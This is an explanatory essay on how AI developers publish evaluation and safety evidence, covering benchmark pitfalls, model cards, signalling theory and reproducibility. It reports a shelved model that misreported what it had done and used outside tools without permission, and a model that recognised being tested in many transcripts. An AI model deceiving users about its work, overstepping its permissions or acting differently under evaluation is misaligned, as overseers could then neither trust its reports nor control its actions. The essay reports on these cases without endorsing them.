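# Publishing Evaluation and Safety Evidence with an AI Model: What Teams Release, Why Most Do Not, and What It Does for Trust

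## What teams publish when they release a model

Publishing evaluation and safety evidence means releasing an AI model together with the files and documents, called artefacts here, that support its developer's claims about it. Most of these claims are that the model does well on some test or that it is safe enough to release. An artefact might be a table of scores, a folder of test code, the model's full answers or a safety report of several hundred pages. Nobody has settled what a team ought to include. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only starting to appear.

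A team releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the team. The most important thing it can release is the weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If anyone can download them, the model is open-weight. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats weights, code, training data and documentation as separate components, so a team can release some and withhold others. Plenty of open-weight models come with very little evaluation or safety evidence, while some closed models come with a great deal.

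### What a bare score leaves out

Suppose a team announces, "Our model scores 84% on this test." The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare models. If it has 500 questions, the model answered 420 correctly. The score is the result of a procedure that the announcement doesn't describe, though an outsider would reasonably read the score as a property of the model, like its size.

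A model's score depends on the prompt, the text it receives. The team may have given each question alone (zero-shot), put several solved examples before it (few-shot), or asked the model to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought), and the same model can score quite differently under each. The score also depends on the sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Another setting caps the answer's length, and a model that hits the cap partway through a solution usually gets no credit. Many recent models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason. Even the people who ran the test can easily get these details wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected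 the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high".

The number of attempts can affect a score more than any of this. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* on a single try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 0.84 when *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 2. So a team can truthfully report a score of 84% for a model that is right 60% of the time, if it counts a question as solved when either of two attempts is right. (Real questions differ in difficulty, so a second attempt helps somewhat less than this.) The label pass@1 means that the model had one attempt. The rest of the scoring rule also matters. For example, a program that requires an exact match with the answer key will mark "0.5" wrong where the key has "1/2".

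It may also be unclear which model a score belongs to and which test produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so one configuration's score in those fields may not hold for the other. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an accuracy score that the comparison site Artificial Analysis reported for MATH-500, a 500-question subset of the MATH benchmark.

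Last, a reader cannot see the runs that the team left out. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 points above the model's true mean. A team may also have run twelve benchmarks and announced only the eight that went well. A reader also cannot tell from the score whether the training data contained test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it inflates a score without making the model better at the task.

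When the announcement adds that a rival scores 79%, all of these gaps apply to the rival's score too. The fair way to compare the models is to run both under one setup. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found such comparisons in only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models.

### The files and documents

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark. It gives the model each question, collects the answer and scores it. It can also write an evaluation log, which records every prompt, the model's full answer, the score and the settings. Other people who have the harness, the settings and access to the model can try to re-run the evaluation and see whether they get the reported result.

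A methodology document explains in prose how a team designed, ran and scored an evaluation, and what it left out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good idea of what such a document should contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, including the European Union, wrote this guidance for testers independent of the developer. In it, "evaluation protocol" means the full set of procedures for choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses. Testers often adjust the protocol during an evaluation, such as by rewording a prompt that the model keeps refusing. Under the guidance, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

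The term "probe report" can mean a report on a fixed set of test prompts aimed at a particular behaviour. It can also mean a report on a probe in the technical sense, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and estimates whether some concept or state is present. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes something similar to the technical kind. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, the range in which the readouts tie this recognition to a concrete choice the model makes.

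The documents most readers see are model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results. A system card is a longer report, usually from a large laboratory, on safety tests, risks and safeguards.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group working mostly at Google, introduced the model card. Commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when researchers found that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women. As a remedy, the paper proposed a record of one or two pages, with sections ranging from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and with separate test results for each demographic group. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Meta argued that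 a card for one model gives an incomplete picture because a product combines many models with other software. OpenAI then used the name "system card" for reports on its generative models. Its *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), on an image generator, covers testing by outside experts, evaluations of key risks and the measures taken against them. The reports have since become much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages.

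Model cards vary in how much they disclose. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, points out that Meta's card for its language model LLaMA broke the training data down by source, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The original model card template also doesn't ask for everything that the 84% claim leaves open. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) observes that the template predates general-purpose models and has no rule for linking each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method.

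### Capability and safety, and who did the measuring

A capability result shows how well a model can do tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software. A safety result is evidence about whether the model will cause harm. It may come from a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, or from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find a way past its safeguards. Google's *Explore a model card*, a guide to the company's cards, has separate entries for performance and safety.

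When a capability is itself dangerous, a capability result is also safety evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins by reporting that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI reports this result because it determines which protections the release needs. A developer wants a high score on a maths benchmark and will look for the prompt that produces it, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score is more reassuring, and a team can get one simply by not trying very hard.

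Safety results are also harder to summarize in one number. Dhar and colleagues found that the documentation for OLMo 2, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave safety as a single average of 80.6 over six datasets, so readers can't tell how the model does on toxicity or bias. A test that finds no failures covers only what the testers tried. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

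Results also differ in who measured them. A result may be self-reported, meaning that the team that built the model measured it, or it may come from an outside tester, an organisation or person independent of the developer. One document can include both kinds. For example, the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of advanced models, as a subsection of Anthropic's system card.

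### Five levels of evidence

How much a reader can check depends on what the team publishes with the number. The five levels below show this for the 84% claim.

1. **Score alone.** "Our model scores 84% on this test." The reader can believe it or not.
2. **Score with settings.** "Version 1.2 of our model scores 84% on all 500 questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, temperature 0.6, a cap of 8,000 tokens, one attempt per question and exact-match scoring, averaged over four runs." Now the reader can tell whether a comparison with another model is fair, and could try to rebuild the test. The description might still be wrong or incomplete.
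3. **Runnable code.** The team adds the harness, its configuration and the command that starts it. A reader with access to the model runs the command and gets, say, 83.6%. The code also settles questions that prose tends to skip, such as how the program picks the final answer out of a page of reasoning.
4. **Raw outputs.** The team adds the evaluation logs. A reader can count the 420 right answers in a run without ever running the model, and can notice that the scorer rejected a dozen correct answers over their formatting. A log from one run cannot rule out that the team made ten runs and kept the best.
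5. **Outside confirmation.** An outside tester runs the evaluation and reports 83%. The reader now has a number that does not come from the party selling the model.

The levels are ordered by how much a reader can check, so a score published alone may still be accurate. Teams can also skip levels, for example by having an outside tester confirm a result while keeping the code and logs private.

Real releases often fall near the bottom of the list. Dhar and colleagues tried to recover the test details behind three released models from public documents. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a score of 84.8 on MATH-500 but could not establish the scoring rule or the prompting, so this is a score alone. For OLMo 2, they found a score of 85.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, along with the scoring rule (exact match) and the use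 of eight solved examples that showed step-by-step reasoning. This is a score with at least some of its settings, though they often had to find the scoring rule for OLMo 2's results in other papers. The two scores are close but come from different tests, and a reader could begin to recreate only the OLMo 2 test.

### Large laboratories and small teams

There are two kinds of publishers. The first is large laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models from scratch, mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, and have staff to write long system cards. Readers of these cards include business customers, governments, journalists and safety researchers, few of whom could run the tests themselves.

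Small teams, many of them hobbyists, mostly adapt other people's open-weight models. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) or train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. They also merge several models into one, or quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to fit cheaper hardware. Many publish on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the model card is the README file in the model's folder. The card has a field for the base model or models and another for evaluation results, where the publisher can enter the dataset, metric, value and a link to the source. The typical reader is another developer deciding what to download.

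The two kinds of publisher differ sharply in how much they can spend. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. A hobbyist can therefore afford to test small models but has to rent hardware for anything much bigger, and cannot afford a long safety evaluation by outside experts.

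The hobbyist's readers do have one advantage over the laboratory's. They have the weights, so as long as they keep the file, they can re-run a test on the exact version the team tested. People who use a closed model through an API can't be sure of doing this, because the provider can change the version without notice.

A fine-tune or a merge is a new model, and the base model's safety results may not apply to it, because further training can bring back behaviour that the original developer had trained out. When a small team links to the base model's safety report, it is publishing evidence about a different model from the one it released.

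## Why evidence that can be checked is more believable

Most people who read about a new model will never run its evaluation code or open its logs, but they may still have good reason to trust a score more when those files are public. Economists studying job applicants and sellers of goods developed two explanations in the 1970s and 1980s. In costly signalling, an act is informative because it is easier for people who have something good to offer than for those who don't. In disclosure theory, a seller can prove certain facts, so buyers draw conclusions from whatever the seller leaves unproved. AI releases only partly meet the conditions each explanation requires.

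### Acts that cost a dishonest team more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Any applicant can claim to be productive, so the employer learns little from the claim. Spence argued that the employer can learn more from something applicants choose to acquire, such as education, but only if acquiring it takes productive people less money, time or effort than unproductive people. If it took everyone the same amount, everyone would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing.

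Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so people get either exactly *y*\* or no education. A less productive worker nets 2 − *y*\* with the education and 1 without it, and will skip it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y*\*/2 with it and 1 without it, and will get it if *y*\* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, therefore, all of the more productive workers and none of the less productive ones get the education, and the employer keeps finding that educated applicants are worth 2.

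This sorting can be wasteful. Suppose the groups are equally large and the threshold is 1.5. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 1.25 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off.

A team with a benchmark score might signal that the score is right by publishing the script that produced it. Preparing the script costs about the same whether the score is right or wrong, but a team with a false score risks someone running the script and reporting that the score is false. Call the cost of preparation *c*, the benefit of being believed *B*, and the expected loss from exposure *R*. An honest team will publish if *B* is greater than *c*. A team that knows its score is false will hold back if *B* is less than *c* + *R*. Publishing therefore distinguishes honest teams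 from dishonest ones when *B* is between *c* and *c* + *R*. If nobody can use the script, *R* is zero and there is no such range. Likewise, an expensive-looking report isn't automatically credible, because a dishonest team can pay for design and length too.

Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and he noted that signalling costs serve the same purpose for them as reputation does for more prominent participants. A hobbyist with a new account is in roughly the same position as a job applicant, while a laboratory that releases several models a year has a reputation to lose. Spence also pointed out that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, an evaluation script is evidence that a maths score is right, but not that the model is safe.

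### How far a script should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reader should learn from the publication of a script alone. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 70% of reported scores are sound, meaning that a fair re-run would return the same score. Suppose also that 30% of teams with sound scores publish their scripts, compared with 5% of teams with unsound scores.

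Suppose that out of 1,000 releases, 700 have sound scores, and 210 of these come with a script. The other 300 have unsound scores, and 15 of these come with a script. So 210 of the 225 releases with scripts, or 93%, have sound scores. A reader who was 70% confident that a release's scores were sound should become 93% confident on seeing a script, even without running it.

Of the 775 releases without a script, 490 (63%) are sound, so a reader who assumed that every team without a script was cheating would usually be wrong. A missing script should lower the reader's belief that a release is sound by only seven points, because most sound teams in the example don't publish scripts either.

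Now suppose that 25% of the teams with unsound scores also publish scripts, perhaps because they don't know their scores are wrong or expect nobody to look. There are now 75 scripts behind unsound scores, so a script raises belief only from 70% to 74%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two publication rates, which has fallen from 6 to 1 to 1.2 to 1.

The last row of the table below shows what would happen if nearly all sound teams published. A missing script would then be damning.

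| Sound teams that publish | Unsound teams that publish | Belief after a script | Belief after no script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 93% | 63% |
| 30% | 25% | 74% | 69% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |

Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ between, say, maths benchmarks and safety tests. A reader who runs the script can mostly ignore the rates, because the result is much stronger evidence than the file's existence.

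### When a false claim stops paying

Why would unsound teams publish less often in the first place? Suppose that a team gains *G* from a false claim, in downloads, customers or investment. With probability *q* somebody exposes it, and the team then loses *L*, which includes any part of the gain it has to give back. On average the false claim brings in *G* − *qL*. It doesn't pay when

*qL* > *G*,

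that is, when the chance of exposure times the loss is greater than the gain.

Publishing files works mainly by raising *q*, and it can do this even if very few readers check anything. Suppose a release has 200 readers, each with an independent 1% chance of checking. The chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If every check exposed a false claim, the team would expect to lose by lying if its loss were more than about 1.15 times its gain. With only one such reader, the loss would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

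This result depends heavily on readers checking independently. Suppose instead that half of all releases attract readers who each check with probability 2%, and the other half attract readers who never check, perhaps because the test needs expensive hardware. The average reader still checks 1% of the time, but the chance that a given release gets checked falls to about 49%. A team that can tell its release is in the second half faces no risk of being checked. In the extreme case, all 200 readers follow one well-known reviewer who looks at 1% of releases, and *q* is 1%. The same problem arises when each reader assumes that somebody else has checked.

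The person checking also has to find the fault, and other people have to hear about it. If only one check in five leads to public exposure, the 87% falls to about 33%. Files deter very little if nobody opens them, or if the people who open them can't run them. They might deter a team that wrongly expects readers to check them, but presumably not for long.

The loss also varies. A company that depends on business customers may lose contracts, while an anonymous hobbyist can start again under another name. The condition applies only to teams that know their claim is false. If a team has made an honest mistake, publishing the files gives others a chance to find it, and may also give the team a reason to check its work again before publishing.

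### When silence counts as bad news

Disclosure theory assumes that sellers can't lie about certain facts, only keep quiet about them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a merchant selling closed boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the merchant knows how many are in it, and the buyer can count them after the sale. If the merchant says nothing, a rational buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a merchant with even three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. So the merchant does best by stating the true number.

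Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 5, that all five levels are equally common, and that every seller starts out silent. Buyers will pay for average quality, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The remaining silent sellers now average 2, which gives those with a 3 a reason to prove theirs. The average then falls to 1.5, the sellers with a 2 follow, and only the 1s are left. Economists call this unravelling. Silence is only mildly bad news at the start, but it becomes conclusive evidence of the lowest quality once all the other sellers have proved theirs.

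Grossman's conclusion depends on several conditions. Disclosure must cost almost nothing, buyers must be able to verify the statement cheaply afterwards, and sellers must be unable to get away with lying. Buyers must also know that the seller has the facts, and reason correctly about the seller's motives. They don't need any experience of the seller, which makes the theory useful for new products. In a signalling model, by contrast, the employer must have learned from experience how education and productivity are related.

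Model releases often fail these conditions. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't detailed enough to check. "Our model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim, while "Our model scores 84% under this script" is like the diamond's weight. Readers can't infer much from a developer's failure to prove that its model is safe, because nobody could prove it.

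Grossman looked at warranties in cases where quality is too expensive to describe or verify. It may be hard to show that a car is well made but easy to see whether it has broken down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. If a seller could offer a full warranty and doesn't, buyers should suspect the quality. A team could similarly back a score by offering a reward to anyone whose fair re-run comes out more than two points lower. This would increase the team's loss from a false claim and make it more likely that somebody checks.

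In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. When communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom then supposed that the buyer can take in only some of the data, say eight facts out of twelve. In the equilibrium he found, the salesman reports the eight most favourable facts, but this doesn't fool the buyer, who assumes that each of the other four is no better than the weakest of the eight.

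But the buyer has to know that there were twelve, and readers of a model announcement seldom know how many tests the team ran. Milgrom recognised that he had, in effect, assumed the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't for later work.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies a case in which the seller's own investigation sometimes gives no clear answer. A seller with good results reports them. A seller with bad results stays silent and looks just like one whose results were inconclusive, so buyers can no longer treat silence as proof of low quality. As an invented example, suppose half of all models have some dangerous flaw, and half of all teams test for it, regardless of whether their model has it. Teams that find no flaw announce it, and everyone else says nothing. Of 100 teams, 25 announce a clean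 result and 75 are silent. Fifty of the silent teams have flawed models, so the probability that a silent team's model is flawed is 67%. Without any announcements it would be 50%, and under full unravelling, where only teams with flawed models stay silent, it would be 100%. A team with a bad result therefore gains from leaving readers unsure whether it ran the test. Requiring every team to say which tests it ran, even without the results, would remove much of that uncertainty.

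### What people do with silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player, the receiver, or stayed silent. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Players also reported their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

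Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If the theory were right, only senders with a 1 would have had any reason to stay silent, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw nothing. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

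So it was reasonable for senders to hide bad numbers. Suppose only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and equally many have each. The correct guess after silence is then 1.5. If receivers typically guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it than by showing it, and unravelling stops.

I would expect the problem to be worse outside the laboratory, because the game was unusually kind to the theory.

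Disclosure was free, lying was impossible, and every receiver knew that the sender had a number. But a team that publishes no script may have lacked the time to prepare one. Readers of its announcement seldom learn what it omitted, so they get little feedback that might teach them to be suspicious.

### Costly acts by AI developers

Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied this thinking to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They argued that developers' statements of principle weren't enough to earn trust, and that they should make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for evidence to support or contradict. Their proposals covered institutions, software and hardware, and included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and audit trails that record how a system was built and tested. Audits and rewards bear directly on the deterrence condition because they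 pay people to check.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling to AI in a 2023 report by Imbrie and colleagues. The report defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. This differs from Spence's education, which the worker pays for in any case, and is closer to the loss *L* from a false claim. The report describes four kinds:

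- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs priced in from the start, such as investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with a commitment to keep verifying AI systems over time.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can offset them later. One example is investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

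Publishing an evaluation script makes it harder for a team to misreport its score, since anyone can later use the script to check it. A testing facility is weaker evidence by itself, because a developer could build one and then ignore its results. CSET also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and that audiences may misread a signal if they lack context.

A developer can also give up a release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it had done poorly on OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.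 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, after the Journal's story had appeared, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

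Writing a critical safety report takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Shelving a nearly finished model gives up whatever it would have earned, and possibly some ground to competitors. Shelving is therefore stronger and more direct evidence than any report on a released model that the company's tests can change its decisions. Spence's standard, though, is whether a careless developer would have lost more by doing the same. It probably would have, since it would see less benefit in avoiding the harm. But an assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and a company with no interest in safety might have held it back for that reason. Some of the lost income may also only be delayed. Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

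The decision also gave outsiders very little to check. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a set of comments collected for journalists, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the move but said that people need a way to determine how companies make such decisions, with independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but added that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. A reader could reasonably become more confident that OpenAI acts on its test results while learning almost nothing about whether the tests are any good.

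A few months earlier, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. The system card came out in April 2026. Selected technology partners got access instead, so Anthropic gave up less than it would have by shelving the model. Its announcement was also more flattering than OpenAI's. Saying that a model is too capable to release advertises the developer's skill, so a developer might be tempted to say it even if it weren't quite true. It is harder to see what OpenAI would gain by falsely announcing that its newest model deceives its users.

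## Evaluation code, settings and raw outputs

Other people can use an evaluation script to expose a false claim only if they can run it and get a score they can fairly compare with the original. The script alone is seldom enough, because the team may have recorded the versions, settings and data it used elsewhere or not at all. Only about 3% of the scores in the collection behind *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the evaluation research group EvalEval, have a fully documented set-up.

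### Re-running a test

To check a team's claim that its open-weight model scored 84% on a 500-question maths test, a reader first needs the weights the team tested. The team can change the files in its Hugging Face repository after release, so it should publish the revision, an identifier for one exact state of those files. Without it, the reader may test a later upload, and the score would not show whether the original claim was true.

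The reader also needs the right version of the harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU under one harness and 48.8 under another. The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, can also affect the output. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nous Research, which makes open-weight models, found that its engine's default set-up produced more repetitive and degenerate text on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips than on the older H100s, and switched to a different component. The easiest way to publish all of these versions is in a container, a packaged copy of the software with everything it depends on.

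Next, the harness loads the test data. The team should name the dataset, its version and the part it used. If it left out any questions, it should also list the numbers of the ones it used. If the team tested 200 of the 500 questions without saying which, a reader who repeats the evaluation will probably test a different mix of easy and hard ones.

The harness then turns each question into a prompt, using two templates that the team should publish as text. One contains the instructions and any solved examples, and the other, the chat template, adds the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. With the wrong chat template, a model may ramble or put its answer where the harness doesn't look for it. Even a small change can have an effect. Teknium and colleagues found that Hermes 4 behaved very differently when they changed the marker for the model's own turn from "assistant" to "me".

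A configuration file should record the sampling settings, including the cap on answer length, which is easy to overlook and can change a score substantially. The smallest Hermes 4 model hit its 40,960-token limit on 60% of its attempts at LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and scored 28.6. After further training taught it to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens and answer, it scored 42.5. A reader who re-runs a reasoning model with a low cap will mostly measure how often it finishes.

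The file should also give the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, though the same seed won't guarantee the same text on different hardware. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model outputs, and the text after it may change too.

Some requests to the model may time out during an evaluation. If the harness marks those questions wrong and carries on, the score falls for a reason unrelated to the model. Nous Research's harness stops with an error by default, so that somebody notices the failure. For other harnesses, the reader needs a log that separates failed requests from wrong answers.

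Code called a parser then finds the final answer in the model's text. Nous Research checked one popular framework's parser for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that it disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of the answers 7.3% of the time. The effect on the score could be smaller, since some disagreements may cancel out, but the parser alone could account for a gap of several points between two models. The team should therefore publish the parser along with the answer key and the scoring rule. If another model judges the answers, the team should also publish that model's exact version and the instructions it was given.

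### How big a gap matters

The reader's score will almost never match the published one exactly. Suppose a model would correctly answer a fraction *p* of all questions of some kind, and a test contains *n* of them chosen at random. The score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of such tests will give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is 5.5 points either way. With the same *p* and all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the margin is 2.2 points.

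If the team and the reader each test a separate random set, both scores have this error, and the margin for the difference is √2 times as large. For two sets of 200 questions, that margin is 7.8 points, so a reader who gets 74% has not refuted a claim of 80%. A matching score does not confirm the claim very precisely either, because 80% on 200 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy of 75%.

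If both runs use the same questions, neither can get an easier set by luck, so their scores can differ only because of randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the model always gets 140 of the 200 questions right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 80%. The standard deviation from run to run is √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2 questions, which is 1.6 points. Two runs will usually fall within 4.4 points of each other.

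Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. Teknium and colleagues took 64 answers to each question from AIME, an American maths competition, which cuts the noise to an eighth of a single run's. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and repeated runs don't measure how the model would do on 30 different questions.

Some gaps between scores are too large to be due to chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its margin of error is under one point. The 15-point difference between LLaMA's two scores must therefore have come from the evaluation set-up.

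### What agent tests add

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, the agent receives a bug report from a real software project and has to change the code so that a set of automatic checks passes. A subset called SWE-bench Verified contains tasks reviewed by 93 software developers, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of those tasks still contain errors.

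To re-run an agent test, the reader also needs the agent program, which gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. NVIDIA's card (2026) for Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, reports SWE-bench scores under three such programs, next to those of a Qwen model from Alibaba:

| Agent program | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 60.47 | 66.40 |
| OpenCode | 59.20 | 67.40 |
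| Codex | 53.73 | 61.20 |

Qwen scores 6 to 8 points higher than Nemotron under every program. But someone who compared Nemotron's score under OpenHands with Qwen's under Codex would conclude that the models were about equally good.

The team should also publish the agent's limits on time, cost and tool calls, and describe the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. An agent given ten minutes per task will fail some that it would finish in an hour. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* (Chlebus, 2026), a set of NVIDIA conference slides, describes a run of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, in a sandbox that had Python but no search tool or browser. The model kept trying to search the web, and websites blocked it as a bot. Two of the 2,158 questions were stuck for seven days, and the run wasted about 580 hours of processor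 time. A time limit for each question would have stopped those two early, and a proper search tool might have changed the answers.

Chlebus also describes a problem that nobody could have found in the prompt or the sampling settings. NVIDIA ran a test of reasoning over long documents as a chain of jobs on a shared cluster, each with a fixed time window. When a job ran out of time, the next one skipped the finished questions and restarted the unfinished ones. Slow questions, which were often the hard ones, could get two or three attempts while the rest got one. Two runs of the same model gave different scores, partly because of where the time windows fell.

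### Two laboratory packages

NVIDIA and Nous Research both publish far more than most developers, but NVIDIA concentrates on the procedure and Nous Research on the outputs.

NVIDIA has published full evaluation settings with its main models since Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. That model's card (NVIDIA, 2025) links to the configuration files and a tutorial on re-running the tests. The Nemotron 3 Super card does the same and also links to the container. A configuration file is short and fairly readable. The sample file in NVIDIA's *Local Deployment* guide gives the model's name and address, the benchmark, the number of repeats and an instruction to solve each problem step by step and put the final answer in a box. The user passes the file to a launcher, which runs the tests and saves the results and logs.

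The recipe offers a consistent method, which should give users similar scores, but NVIDIA doesn't promise identical ones. In a tutorial for an earlier model, NVIDIA (2025) warns that results may differ because the model generates its text partly at random. NVIDIA tried something similar itself when it ran the base version of Nemotron 3 Super on different serving software and compared the scores with its research team's. According to NVIDIA's *Stage 4*, an evaluation guide, four of the five scores were within 0.32 points of the originals. The fifth, on OpenBookQA, was 1.4 points lower, which is seven questions out of 500.

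The published scores for the finished model agree less well. The guide and the card match on most tests, but not on these:

| Test | Model card | Evaluation guide |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 81.19 | 78.73 |
| Terminal Bench, hard subset | 25.78 | 22.30 |
| TauBench V2, airline tasks | 56.25 | 66.20 |
| IFBench | 72.56 | 75.03 |
| AA-LCR | 58.31 | 59.67 |

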